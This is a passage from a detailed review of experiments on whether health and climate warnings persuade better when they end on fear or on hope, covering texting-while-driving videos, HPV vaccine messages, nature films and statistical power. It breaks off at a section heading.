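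Peinado had made no prediction about endings, which weakens this result. The evidence is also weaker without her adjustments. Based on the unadjusted averages and standard deviations, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8 times in 100 for attitudes and 17 times in 100 for self-efficacy. Adjusting is legitimate, since it removes differences between people that have nothing to do with the videos, but Peinado chose what to adjust for by checking which traits mattered in the same data.

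The consistency of the pattern counts in its favour. Peinado compared the two kinds of ending on 12 outcomes, including depth of thought and how many kinds of people viewers talked to. Seven differed significantly, all in favour of ending on the crash. If the ending made no difference, chance would produce fewer than one such result on average. But the outcomes overlap, so they are not 12 independent pieces of evidence.

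The direct comparison of the two shift videos, which matters most to a campaigner choosing how to order the same material, was inconclusive. The video that ended on the crash did slightly better on attitudes, self-efficacy and intentions, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment was too small to settle the matter, with about 85 people per video when it needed roughly 430 per video for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19.

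The shift videos were also longer (80 seconds, compared with 50 and 54 for the single-valence videos), so length may explain some of their greater intensity. Length can't explain the effect of endings, because each kind of ending had one short video and one long one.

A bigger difficulty is that none of the videos ended on the crash. After the clips, all four showed the same screens of text, which told viewers that texting makes a crash 23 times more likely, that it is easy to wait or pull over, and that they should talk to friends and family about the danger. Even people who saw the crash last therefore received advice after it. The two shift videos also left people with similar feelings. Fear averaged 3.56 when the crash came last and 3.31 when it came first, and hope averaged 2.62 and 2.82 respectively, but no emotion differed significantly. The experiment gives some support to showing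 the danger late in a message, but it did not test ending on the danger alone.

The two earlier experiments by Carrera and colleagues, both about drinking, can't settle the question either, because each tested only one order. In one, a character celebrates an academic success, drinks too much and dies. In the other, a character nearly dies from drinking and recovers happily. Each story produced stronger intentions to drink moderately than a purely negative version did, so a message with an emotional shift did better whether it ended in death or in recovery.

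### What viewers did in the following week

A week later, Peinado asked people whether they had talked to anybody about the video or about texting while driving. Among those whose video ended on the crash, 41.5% had, compared with 26.5% of those whose video ended on the safe clip. Of those who saw no video, 30% had talked about texting while driving, so ending on the crash seems to have added about 11 percentage points and ending on the safe clip nothing.

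The conversations also opposed texting more strongly after the video that ran from safe to crash. On Peinado's scale from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.64, compared with 4.91 after the video that ran from crash to safe. Peinado thought the second video might even do some harm. Since it follows the usual order of a fear appeal, she suggested that campaigners may have to reconsider that order if other studies find the same thing.

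That claim is stronger than the data support. Only 23 people had talked after the crash-to-safe video and 33 after the other. Comparing only those who talked also loses the benefit of random assignment, since different videos may prompt different kinds of people to talk. The highest score, 6.00, came from 21 people who had seen no video. Peinado found that these people already had strongly negative attitudes to texting while driving, which may be why they brought it up.

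Talking may not have changed much in any case. People who talked felt more at risk and more able to leave the phone alone a week later. But once Peinado controlled for their intentions immediately after the video, having talked no longer predicted either belief. Those intentions better predicted how people felt and drove a week later, and they were the only persuasive outcome that the ending had not affected.

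Ending on the crash could still lead to safer driving by raising self-efficacy. That ending raised self-efficacy at first, and among people who had talked and had also driven that week, those with higher self-efficacy had texted on fewer days. But only 77 people had done both, and Peinado linked the videos to driving only through a chain of intermediate measures. She warned that the small number calls her findings about behaviour into question.

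### From the dissertation to the published paper

Nearly a decade later, Peinado and Nabi published the experiment as *Emotional shifts in health messages as a strategy for generating talk* (2024). They report 333 participants, which matches the 339 people who saw a video minus the six who skipped the second questionnaire. Their abstract stresses that emotional shifts generated more talk by arousing more intense emotion and deeper thought. It does not mention endings, although the abstract of Peinado's dissertation had reported that messages ending on negative emotion did more to change beliefs and attitudes and led to more talk.

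The claim that shifts generated more talk rests on an indirect effect in Peinado's dissertation. Talk was equally common after shift and single-valence videos, at 34%. But shift videos were more intense, people thought more about intense videos, and people who thought more were more likely to talk. In Peinado's model, the strengths of these links are 0.14, 0.35 and 0.24. Their product, about 0.012, is the effect of changing the type of video by one standard deviation. Because about half the viewers saw each type, switching from a single-valence video to a shift video is a change of two standard deviations. It would raise talk by about 0.024 of a standard deviation along this route, or roughly one percentage point. The totals could still be equal if something else about shift videos made people talk less, but a campaign would notice no difference.

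Advice to practitioners has followed the published account. Scherer's summary for the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *Shifting emotions in messages increases behavior change and message-sharing*, recommends switching between positive and negative emotions but doesn't say which should come last. A campaigner who followed this might well choose the familiar order, from crash to safety. In the table, the group that watched that video had the least opposed attitudes and the lowest self-efficacy of all five groups, including the one that watched nothing. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support that order.

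In the MMR experiment, fear followed by hope worked better, but only for activism and only among people to whom the issue mattered. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because nobody has run both tests on the same audience with the same outcomes.

### Climate appeals with different endings

According to *The Upside of Climate Pessimism*, a 2024 opinion article in Undark, hope has become a kind of mantra in climate communication, and many climate scientists with grim views of the future keep them to themselves. Their silence would be a mistake if pessimism were more persuasive than hope.

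*Optimistic vs. Pessimistic Endings in Climate Change Appeals*, by Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues (2020), tested endings more cleanly than Peinado had, because participants in its first two studies saw the same material until an optimistic or pessimistic ending. The paper also examined fatalistic endings, according to *Impact Of Affective Endings Of Climate Change Appeals*, Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates. Under the EPPM, the difference between pessimism and fatalism matters because thinking that things will probably go badly leaves room for action, while thinking that nothing anyone does will help takes perceived efficacy to zero.

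Morris and colleagues expected pessimistic endings to work better, and found that they increased people's sense of risk. Faunalytics adds that this applied mainly to groups who were not engaged with the issue. In *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they’re pessimistic*, written for the British Psychological Society, Reynolds (2020) also reported that pessimistic endings could engage people more than optimistic ones.

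This is compatible with the evidence for ending on hope if the best ending depends on the audience. In the MMR and work-stress experiments, a hopeful ending helped people who were already concerned. In the climate experiments, a pessimistic ending raised the sense of risk among people who weren't already concerned. An audience that doesn't feel at risk, like the American households that ignored the radon campaign, may need a message that ends on the threat, while an audience that already feels at risk may need one that ends on hope.

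But a sense of risk is only the first of the two judgements in the EPPM, and people can feel at risk without doing anything. The climate experiments also test whether to add hope to a warning more than they test which order to use. If the shared part of the appeal was alarming, as climate appeals usually are, the optimistic version moved from fear to hope and the pessimistic version was unpleasant throughout. Comparing the two can favour unrelieved warnings over fear followed by hope, but it provides no evidence about hope followed by fear.

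Pessimism doesn't always raise people's sense of risk. In *Narratives of hope and concern*, an experiment with about 880 people, a climate scientist expressed a pessimistic, optimistic or neutral view of climate change. People's sense of risk averaged 4.86 with the pessimistic view, 4.80 with the optimistic one and 4.76 with the neutral one, and the largest gap was only about 0.06 of a standard deviation. Their trust in the scientist did not differ significantly either. The experiment varied the scientist's outlook and not the ending of a message, but it suggests that a gloomy tone alone does little.

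An older climate experiment points the other way. *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a news article that opened with facts from the United Nations' climate panel. For half the participants it closed on apocalyptic consequences, and for the other half on possible solutions, such as technology to cut emissions. Those who read about solutions were more open to believing that global warming exists. The researchers had first asked participants how strongly they believed that the world is just. Someone who believes that people get what they deserve may find an undeserved catastrophe hard to accept and so reject the evidence for it.

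### Good news and complacency

The same readers also had more faith that science could solve the problem. An advocate of ending on the threat would worry about this, because people who trust scientists to deal with climate change may see no need to act themselves.

In 2014, global carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether news of such progress would motivate people to help reduce emissions further or make them complacent. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about how fast the world was cutting emissions.

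Hornsey and Fielding found that readers of the optimistic message felt less at risk, less distressed, and less motivated to help than readers of the pessimistic message. The optimistic message also did not make people feel more capable of making a difference, a benefit the researchers had thought possible. They concluded that there was no evidence that messages about progress are an effective way to communicate.

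The EPPM explains this result well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader rates the threat at 6 and efficacy at 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. News that emissions have stopped growing lowers the threat rating to 4 but doesn't make action seem more useful, so efficacy stays at 7. Efficacy still outweighs threat, so the reader doesn't become defensive. But the threat determines how strongly people respond, and because it has fallen by a third, the reader has less reason to act.

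People who want to end on hope can fairly reply that the message about emissions reported progress, whereas they recommend ending on something the reader can do. A leaflet about house fires could end pleasantly by reporting that fewer homes burned last year than ever before, or by explaining that an alarm takes ten minutes to fit and would give the family time to get out. Both endings might score the same on a questionnaire about hope, but the first lowers the threat and offers no remedy, while the second leaves the threat unchanged and raises efficacy, in line with the EPPM.

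*Neither hope nor fear*, an article on wildlife conservation, makes a similar complaint. Conservationists use hope and optimism interchangeably, and optimistic messages vary so much that comparisons with pessimistic ones are hard to interpret. Because hope depends on uncertainty, news that a problem is going away may produce optimism or relief but reduce hope.

*Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* supports the reply with an experiment in which optimistic messages made people more optimistic and led to more environmentally friendly behaviour, which the researchers observed directly. This is stronger evidence than Hornsey and Fielding's, because they measured motivation rather than behaviour, and it shows that optimism doesn't have to make people complacent. The researchers who ran the experiment acknowledge, though, that hope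 may rest on wishful thinking or denial and lead to inaction.

The reply has limits, because some endings that describe a remedy also suggest that somebody else is taking care of it. An article that ends with new technology for cutting emissions, for example, gives most readers nothing to do. They might come to believe that the technology works (response efficacy) without believing that they can contribute (self-efficacy). Complacency seems most likely after endings of this kind, which are common in messages about problems that individuals can't solve on their own.

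If the ending asks viewers to do something, the two views are close. Peinado's crash-last videos showed the danger and then told viewers to wait, pull over and talk to their friends, and advocates of ending on hope would use the same order. The two sides could still disagree about whether the request should come with uplifting music. In the film about stress at work, that choice had no direct effect on what viewers intended to do.

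## The view that content and audience matter more than order

Most of the experiments on order and endings found small differences, and chance could have produced several of them. One explanation is that once a warning contains a credible threat and a workable remedy, their order hardly matters, and the outcome depends mostly on what people already believed.

Whichever order the leaflet uses, the father without a smoke alarm finishes it knowing that smoke can block the stairs and that an alarm takes ten minutes to fit. Under the EPPM, his response depends on what he now believes, which should be the same either way. If he already thinks alarms are useless because his neighbour's goes off whenever she makes toast, he will probably dismiss the advice wherever it appears in the leaflet.

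Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on what a warning should contain, so the claim about content is fairly easy to check. The claim about order is harder to check, because showing that a difference is absent or too small to matter takes a lot of data.

### What a warning contains

The broadest evidence comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that statistically pooled earlier experiments, covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. The experiments compared a fear appeal with a milder message or no message. On average, the fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 of a standard deviation in the intended direction. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the fear appeal would be more persuaded than one who didn't about 58 times in 100.

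Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when they included a statement about response efficacy or self-efficacy. Appeals without such a statement were less effective but did not backfire on average, a milder result than Witte's account of fear control would suggest.

In an experiment by Wong and Cappella, a fear appeal had almost no effect without an efficacy statement (−0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81), with nearly 280 people in each comparison. Other experiments don't fit this pattern. When Wurtele and Maddux tested messages about exercise, the largest effect (1.42) came from the version with no efficacy statement, although each estimate was based on only 40 people.

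Making a message more frightening had less effect. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.24). A campaign that already frightens people moderately would probably gain more by adding a remedy than by adding fear.

The remedy also depends on the threat. *Threatening communication* pooled the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (effect size 0.31), and efficacy changed it only when threat was high (effect size 0.71). But in an experiment with the same design, reported in *Fear the Flu, Not the Flu Shot* (2019), the threatening material made people more afraid without changing their attitudes or intentions. The efficacy material improved both attitudes and intentions,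 whatever the level of threat, and neither kind of material affected behaviour.

This is good evidence that content matters, but it can't separate the effect of content from the effect of order. The remedy usually comes last, so adding one also changes how the message ends, and some of the advantage of efficacy statements may come from that change. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested 16 hypotheses about fear appeals, none of which concerned the order of the parts.

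Content also has weaker effects than the sceptical view might suggest. In *Designing Effective Health Communications*, Keller and Lehmann (2008) pooled 60 studies with nearly 22,500 participants to examine how 22 message tactics and six audience traits affected people's intentions to follow health advice. Individually, the tactics correlated only weakly with intentions, such as .05 for the amount of fear, .11 for telling one person's story and .13 for stressing social consequences. If the choice of content makes such small differences, order could be worth getting right even if its effect is also small.

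### Three messages about HPV

Christopher Hominski and Carolyn Lin ran the experiment that looks most favourable to the sceptical view, reported in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*. They randomly assigned 440 American students to read one of three messages, with about 147 students per message. The first gave only facts: most people will be exposed to HPV, many infections clear up without harm, and the vaccines are highly effective. The second added a passage meant as a threat, and the third followed that threat with a passage meant to give hope.

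Hominski and Lin expected the version with hope to arouse the strongest emotional response and the strongest intention to get vaccinated, but the results supported neither prediction. On a seven-point scale of how much people's emotions had shifted, the averages were 3.02 for facts only, 3.18 for facts and threat, and 3.23 for facts, threat and hope. Only the unvaccinated students were asked about their intentions, and the choice of message made no significant difference to their answers.

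Unvaccinated students' prior views of vaccines accounted for about 13% of the variation in their intentions, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis, while the choice of message accounted for about 1%. Among students who read only the facts, vaccinated students rated the vaccine's effectiveness at 6.38 out of 7 and unvaccinated students rated it at 5.39. Unvaccinated students' ratings differed little across the three messages, at 5.39, 5.65 and 5.43.

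These results are weaker evidence against emotional flow than they seem, because the messages may have produced very little of it. The "threat" was that laboratory research has not established how well antibody tests indicate immunity, and that scientists have not identified the minimum level of antibodies that protects people. This describes no illness or harm. Any worry it caused probably came from doubt about the vaccine, which under the EPPM lowers response efficacy instead of raising threat. The passage meant to give hope then reported that more than 98% of vaccinated people develop antibodies and that doctors strongly recommend the vaccine, which mostly countered that doubt.

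Few students seem to have noticed a change of tone. Hominski and Lin asked them to pick the description that matched their message, and only a minority of those who read the longer versions recognised the intended shift. Among those who read only the facts, answers did not differ significantly across the three descriptions. Hominski and Lin took this to confirm that the tone was constant, but guessing would have produced the same pattern.

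The experiment also did not test order, because no version put hope before threat. Even the facts-only version mentioned the vaccine, so the experiment can only show the effect of adding a passage to a message that already recommends it.

Prior beliefs didn't explain most of the outcome either. Together, all the predictors that Hominski and Lin measured explained 26% of the variation in intentions. The emotional shift that students reported had a weight of 0.19 in the analysis, not far below the 0.31 for prior views of vaccines. This suggests that feelings may matter even when the choice of message does not. As with Nabi and Myrick's data on hope, though, it doesn't show that the feeling caused the intention.

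An earlier experiment on the same vaccine shows that changing a message's content can make a difference. In *Examining HPV threat-to-efficacy ratios in the Extended Parallel Process Model*, Carcioppolo, Jensen and colleagues (2013) varied how much of a message dealt with the threat and how much with the remedy. A leaflet with six sentences about smoke and three about alarms, for example, has a ratio of 2:1. Hominski and Lin report that messages with a 1:1 ratio did most to strengthen young women's intentions to get vaccinated. Carcioppolo and colleagues also found that a message about genital warts led to stronger intentions, partly because it gave people more confidence in the vaccine. Swapping the order of threat and remedy doesn't change the ratio, so someone who holds the sceptical view would advise a campaigner to get the proportions right first.

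### Wonder and loss in nature films

In *Awesome, Awful* (2024), Chris Skurka, a communication researcher at Penn State, and three colleagues tested whether combining nature's beauty with the damage people have done to it persuades viewers. They showed 979 American adults a video about coral reefs or forests, or an unrelated one. The nature videos showed only beauty, only destruction, beauty followed by destruction, or destruction followed by beauty. Peinado's study of texting while driving used the same four-version design, with fewer people and one topic.

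Skurka and colleagues looked for the contrast effects that Peinado described, which would make hope and awe stronger after destruction, and fear and sadness stronger after beauty. They found none for any of the four emotions. This removes one reason to think that order matters, although a shift in emotion could still affect attention or defensiveness without making the last feeling stronger.

The videos that combined beauty and destruction produced more poignancy, the bittersweet feeling people may have on the last day of school, and people who felt more of it were more willing to share the video. But overall, the combined videos did not lead to stronger intentions to share or more support for environmental policies than videos that showed only beauty or only destruction. Poignancy seems to have increased willingness to share a little, while something else about the combined videos may have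 reduced it. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Skurka and two colleagues suggest that people may have found the combination manipulative and become defensive.

All four nature videos increased support for environmental policies compared with the unrelated video, which was about something like dollar bills. This fits the idea that the effect comes from content. But the video that showed only beauty, with no threat, also increased support, which is some evidence against the view that a message needs both a threat and a remedy.

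The result may not apply to warnings that end on hope, because a healthy reef is pleasant to look at but, unlike a remedy, doesn't give viewers a way to act.

### People who do not yet follow the advice

Prior beliefs can determine how willing people are to act regardless of the message, as in the HPV experiment, or they can determine which message works. In the second case, a campaigner who knows the audience also needs to think about order.

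*Converting the unconverted* (Keller, 1999) reports two experiments in which the most persuasive health message depended on the audience. The conventional fear appeal, which arouses a lot of fear and describes the consequences before the recommendations, was more persuasive for people who already followed the advice. People who didn't follow it were more persuaded when the message aroused less fear or gave the recommendations first. These messages made them feel more at risk, think the consequences more serious and the advice more effective, and feel more able to follow it. They were also less likely to argue with the message.

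The EPPM can explain why a threat is more convincing after the remedy. Suppose, with invented numbers from 0 to 10, that the father starts with an efficacy rating of 3 because of his neighbour's alarm. If he reads about the smoke first, his sense of threat rises to 7 while his efficacy is still 3. He is past the critical point, so he starts telling himself that the leaflet exaggerates, and by the time he gets to the advice he has stopped taking it seriously. If he reads first about a better kind of alarm, his efficacy rises to 8. The smoke then raises his sense of threat to 7, and he has no need to argue it away. The two orders contain the same facts but leave him with different beliefs, because his reaction to the first half affects how he takes in the second, whereas the sceptical view assumes that he simply adds the two together.

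Pessimistic endings to climate messages raised the sense of risk among people who weren't engaged with the issue. Keller's result fits this finding, because a message that gives its recommendations first ends on the threat. It also fits the MMR experiment, where moving from fear to hope helped only people who found the issue highly relevant. But Keller's explanation is that giving the remedy first stops people from dismissing the threat, not that unresolved fear stays with them. A grim ending with no remedy before it would therefore lose that benefit.

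Tannenbaum and colleagues found less sign that the audience matters. Fear appeals worked about as well for people who hadn't started to change their behaviour as for those who had, and about as well in individualist cultures as in collectivist ones. They worked better in audiences with more women. These findings don't contradict Keller's, because Tannenbaum and colleagues tested whether fear appeals in general suit one audience better than another, while Keller tested which order suits each. About 85% of the variation between the pooled studies' results couldn't be explained by chance. The topic, the medium and whether the participants were students didn't account for it either, so other influences, possibly including order, may help explain it.

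If Keller is right, an experiment that mixes both audiences could show no average effect of order even though order affects everyone in it. Suppose half the viewers already follow the advice and do 0.3 standard deviations better with fear-then-hope, while the other half do 0.3 better with hope-then-fear. The average difference would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at that would conclude that order is irrelevant. An agency that believed this would miss the chance to show each group the version that suits it.

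### How many people an order experiment needs

Even without opposite effects, an experiment can miss a real difference because it has too few people. The chance that it will detect a difference of a given size is its statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a comparison of two groups, with the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

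2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. If d is 0.2, this is 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 390 people per group. Halving the difference to 0.1 quadruples the number to about 1,570.

A difference of 0.2 would be a lot to expect from order alone. Fear appeals improve outcomes by 0.29 on average, but most of the experiments behind that figure compared a frightening message with something much milder or with nothing, which is a bigger change than rearranging one message. The table shows each experiment's chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, assuming equal group sizes and a simple comparison of two averages.

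| Experiment | Comparison | People per group | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peinado's texting videos | Crash then safe, against the reverse | About 85 | 26% |
| MMR videos | Fear then hope, against the reverse | About 193 | 50% |
| Hominski and Lin | Any two messages, all students | About 147 | 40% |
| Hominski and Lin | Any two messages, unvaccinated students | About 80 | 24% |
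| *Awesome, Awful* | Beauty then destruction, against the reverse | About 196 | 51% |
| *Awesome, Awful* | Both combined videos, against both single-valence ones | About 392 | 80% |

Only the last comparison reached 80% power, and it tested whether a shift helps, not which order is better. None of the comparisons between two orders had much more than a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2.

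A null result from a small experiment is weak evidence that order makes no difference. If someone thinks it equally likely that order makes a difference of 0.2 standard deviations and that it makes none, an experiment with 80 people per group should change their view only slightly. It would find nothing significant 95% of the time if order made no difference, and 76% of the time if it made a difference of 0.2. A null result should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that order makes no difference from 50% to about 56%. The same result with 392 people per group would raise it to about 83%. The finding that combined nature videos persuade no better than single-valence ones is therefore fairly informative, but the null result on HPV vaccination intentions is not.

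The HPV experiment's estimate has the same weakness. The choice of message explained 1% of the variation. A difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between the best and worst messages, with the third halfway between, would explain about that much, and a difference of that size is nearly the average effect of a fear appeal. But with so few people, chance alone would produce about 0.8%, so the estimate is consistent with a useful difference or with none.

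Small experiments are a problem for the other two views as well. With 193 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.2 to reach significance. If the true advantage of fear-then-hope were 0.1, an experiment the size of the MMR one would usually miss it, and its estimate of any significant advantage would be at least twice the true size. Differences between audiences are even harder to establish. If order made a difference of 0.2 for the concerned half of an audience and none for the other half, showing that the two halves differ would take about 1,570 people per order. The finding that hopeful endings help mainly people to whom the danger already matters needs repeating with far more people.

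To support the sceptical view directly, researchers would have to decide what difference is too small to matter and then show that the effect of order is smaller than that. If they chose 0.1 standard deviations and order had no effect, they would need about 1,700 people per version for an 80% chance of showing it. They would also have to measure beforehand whether people already followed the advice, because order could have opposite effects on those who did and those who didn't, and these could cancel out even in a large study.

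## Whether audiences feel the shift and whether the feeling persuades

The three views differ on whether a message persuades because fear gives way to hope, because unease lasts, or because of people's beliefs, whatever they feel. A researcher who only counts how many people fitted a smoke alarm, without measuring what they felt or believed, can't tell which view is right, even if one version of the leaflet clearly works better.

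To find out, researchers have to record feelings as they change and then check whether the changes lead to persuasion, and both steps are harder than they look.

### Ways to record a changing feeling

The simplest way to measure an emotional shift is to ask people several times what they feel, as the influenza and MMR researchers did. Researchers can tell hope from relief if they ask about both. But each question interrupts the message, and stopping to rate one's fear may change that fear.

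Asking all the questions at the end avoids interrupting the audience but relies on memory. Winkler, Appel and colleagues (2022), in *The Experience of Emotional Shifts in Narrative Persuasion*, warn that as a memory fades, people may rely on general beliefs about emotions instead. Someone who has forgotten how a film about a house fire felt may report fear because they believe fires are frightening.

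A dial or slider, like the one in the experiment on stress at work, records feelings every second without stopping the film. But while watching, people can rate only one quality of their feelings at a time, or two at most. If the scale runs from unpleasant to pleasant, a viewer whose fear turns to anger may not move the slider, although Nabi would count this as an emotional shift. Hope, relief and pride all move it the same way, so this scale can't show that hope in particular persuades.

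Winkler and colleagues used a recall method that measures each emotion separately. Readers write an "E" in the margin whenever they feel something. After they finish reading, they return to each mark and rate how much anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust they felt there, from 1 to 7. Seeing the mark should help them remember the moment more accurately. Earlier research on similar methods is encouraging. In one experiment, people went through a threatening scene in virtual reality and later rated their arousal while watching a recording of it. Their ratings closely followed their skin conductance and heart rate, measured during the scene.

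Winkler and colleagues used the ratings to calculate the number of emotional shifts and their intensity. The number of shifts is how many times a reader's strongest emotion changes, and the intensity is the sum of every rise and fall in her ratings. In an invented example, a reader rates her emotions at three moments in a story about a fire. Her fear is 6, 4 and 2, her happiness is 1, 2 and 6, and her other ratings stay the same. Her strongest emotion changes once, from fear to happiness, so the number of shifts is 1. The intensity is 2 + 2 for fear plus 1 + 4 for happiness, or 9.

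One problem with this method is that writing an "E" may make readers watch their feelings more closely than usual. In a pilot study with 146 students, students made between 4 and 122 marks, and 50 ran out of time to rate theirs. Winkler and colleagues then limited readers to their 24 most important marks, but a reader who rates more moments still has more chances to record a shift. The list of six emotions also leaves out hope, so these scores can't show a shift from fear to hope.

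Physiological measures track viewers continuously and don't depend on what they report. The heart slows when people take in what they see and hear, so researchers treat a slowing heart as a sign of attention. Arousal makes people sweat, which raises skin conductance. Electrodes above the eyebrow record activity in the corrugator, the muscle that draws the brows together, and more activity suggests a more unpleasant feeling. But these measures give little information about which emotion a viewer feels. Skin conductance may rise because someone is frightened, excited or annoyed.

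### Readers notice a change of mood

Audiences usually feel a vivid change of mood in a message. Alam gave 347 students at the University of Georgia one of four versions of a story about Justin, a student who drinks vodka mixed with Red Bull. In the pleasant half he has a great night out with friends, and in the unpleasant half he has a cardiac arrest and ends up in hospital. Some students read only one half, and others read both, in one order or the other.

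People who read both halves reported that their feelings changed by an average of 2.94 points from one half to the other, on a scale from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). Those who read only one half still reported a change of 1.45 points between its beginning and its end. *Emotional shifts, event-congruent emotions, and transportation in narrative persuasion* (Schmidt, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result from an experiment in which people listened to a steadily happy story. Their feelings grew more pleasant as they listened, from 0.47 to 2.02 on a scale from −3 to 3.

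A change in intensity also counts as an emotional shift, so the experiments compare messages with a large shift to messages with a smaller one. If shifts do persuade, this comparison would understate their effect.

Alam's readers also felt the ending more strongly when it followed the opposite mood. Those who read only the unpleasant half rated their feelings at the end 2.63 on average, compared with 1.66 for those who read the pleasant half first. Pleasant endings averaged 3.97 alone and 4.51 after the unpleasant half. Excitation transfer and contrast would both predict this effect, although it did not appear with Peinado's videos or the nature films in *Awesome, Awful*.

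Even the higher of the two pleasant scores was only just above the middle of the scale, which isn't surprising. In the version that ended pleasantly, Justin's heart stopped and then he remembered the fun he had been having earlier that night. Readers might have felt wistful, but the ending offered no remedy or reason for hope.

### Whether shifts draw people into a story

Nabi and Green argued that emotional shifts persuade partly by deepening transportation, or absorption in a story. Absorbed people picture the events, share the characters' feelings and argue back less, so they should be more likely to accept what the story implies, such as that mixing alcohol with energy drinks is dangerous.

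Alam found some support for this. On a seven-point scale, transportation averaged 4.52 among students who read both halves and 4.11 among those who read one. Students who read both halves also identified more with Justin, or put themselves in his place (3.94 against 3.39).

Order mattered much less. Transportation averaged 4.56 when the story ended in hospital and 4.45 when it ended at the bar, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If stories persuade by absorbing people, these results are a reason to include both moods but give little reason to prefer one order.

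Alam's claim that shifts also persuaded people depends on a chain of four links. The shift made readers more absorbed in the story (0.16). Readers who were more absorbed thought that mixing the drinks had more serious consequences (0.26), those who thought so had a worse opinion of the practice (−0.55), and people with a worse opinion were less inclined to do it (0.55). The product of the four numbers is about −0.013. As with Peinado's videos, doubling the product gives the effect of switching from a story with one mood to a story with two. The switch would lower intentions by about 0.025 of a standard deviation, which is close to nothing. Intentions already averaged only 2.04 out of 7, so no story could have lowered them much.

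Even the gain in transportation may not come from emotion. The stories with both halves had 419 and 429 words, while the others had 206 and 232. Alam warned that students may have felt more absorbed simply because they had read for longer. She hadn't lengthened the shorter stories because that would have added new details. In 2020 she and her supervisor, Jiyeon So, published an article that reported the same pattern. They also acknowledged that the pleasant-only story contained no information about the risk.

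Other researchers have found no gain in transportation. Ophir, Sangalang and Cappella (2021), in *The emotional flow hypothesis in entertainment-education narratives*, put messages about misinformation on organic tobacco into a story about a romantic date. Their two experiments varied either particular emotions or valence. Readers felt the shifts, but the shifts did not seem to draw them further into the plot or bring them closer to the characters. Ophir and colleagues limit this conclusion to short stories like those in health campaigns. Theirs had about 1,000 words, and a feature film or novel might work differently.

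In two experiments, Schmidt and colleagues compared versions of a story that began and ended the same way but had different middles, keeping the length and events as similar as they could. In one, 100 adults, nearly all students, listened to a nine-minute story about Simon, who has almost finished a degree that he doubts is right for him. His parents tell him they are moving to China, and he feels either inspired by them or left behind. In both versions he changes subject and is happy about it ten years later. In the other experiment, 108 people heard about Maria, an elderly woman whose nurse has more time for her once a robot takes over some of the work. Halfway through, Maria's daughter phones either to confirm a Christmas visit or to cancel it.

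The unhappy middle did not noticeably increase transportation. The correlation between hearing it and feeling absorbed was .06 for Simon's story and .09 for Maria's, where 0 means no relation. Together, the two experiments give an estimate of about .07, with a 95% interval from −.06 to .21. A modest effect is therefore possible, but probably not one as large as Alam's, which is equivalent to a correlation of about .24. The most likely explanation for the difference is that her stories with a shift were twice as long.

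The steadily happy versions were also slightly more persuasive. After Schmidt and colleagues adjusted for what people had believed two to three weeks earlier, the gap was about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale in both experiments. They had predicted the opposite, and they used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, both results fall just short of significance (p = .068 and .052). But if shifts made no difference, chance would produce two gaps this large in the same direction only about 8 times in 1,000.

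One explanation is that pleasant feelings make a story easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Simon's two stories may also differ in the strength of their arguments, since a son inspired by his parents' fresh start has a better reason to change course than one who feels abandoned. This second explanation doesn't apply to Maria's story, because the phone call has nothing to do with robots, yet the gap was about the same size.

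Both experiments tested what happens when an encouraging story turns unhappy. Neither story is a warning, so the experiments did not test whether a frightening message should end with hope.

### What absorbed readers do with their feelings

Winkler and colleagues instead tried to change transportation and looked at how the emotional shifts responded. In one experiment, 128 students read a love story set in a retirement home. Some first read a review that praised the story, some read one that called it superficial, and the rest read no review. In the other, 91 people read a good or bad review and then an article about a farmer in Burkina Faso who held back the desert.

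Readers who were more absorbed in the text, or "transported", recorded more emotional shifts and more intense ones. Transportation correlated with intensity at .45 for the love story and .37 for the article. The questionnaire may account for part of this, because the transportation scale asks people how emotionally involved they were, and someone who has just marked a dozen emotional moments in a story is likely to agree that it involved them.

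The reviews provide a better test, because Winkler and colleagues assigned them at random. In the experiment about the farmer, transportation was 0.67 standard deviations higher after a good review than after a bad one. If transportation caused shifts as strongly as the correlation suggests, the shifts should have been about 0.25 more intense (0.67 × 0.37), but they were only 0.09 more intense. For the love story, transportation also differed by 0.67 between no review and a bad review, and the intensity of the shifts differed by 0.35, close to the expected 0.30. With fewer than 50 people in each group, neither result is precise enough to show whether transportation causes shifts that strongly.

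Shifts did not reliably predict what readers believed in either experiment. The abstract reports a link between shifts and people's feelings about the inhabitants of the Sahel, the region where the farmer lives, but neither correlation (.13 and .20) was statistically significant. Shifts were associated with a greater willingness to share the article.

Schmidt and colleagues found more favourable evidence for Nabi and Green's theory. Among people who heard Simon's story with an unhappy middle, those who were more absorbed agreed more with its message. Absorption made almost no difference to agreement among those who heard the steadily happy version. The pattern for Maria's story was similar but weaker, and could be due to chance. Changing the mood may therefore make absorption matter more to persuasion without making people more absorbed.

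### Arousal, attention and suspicion

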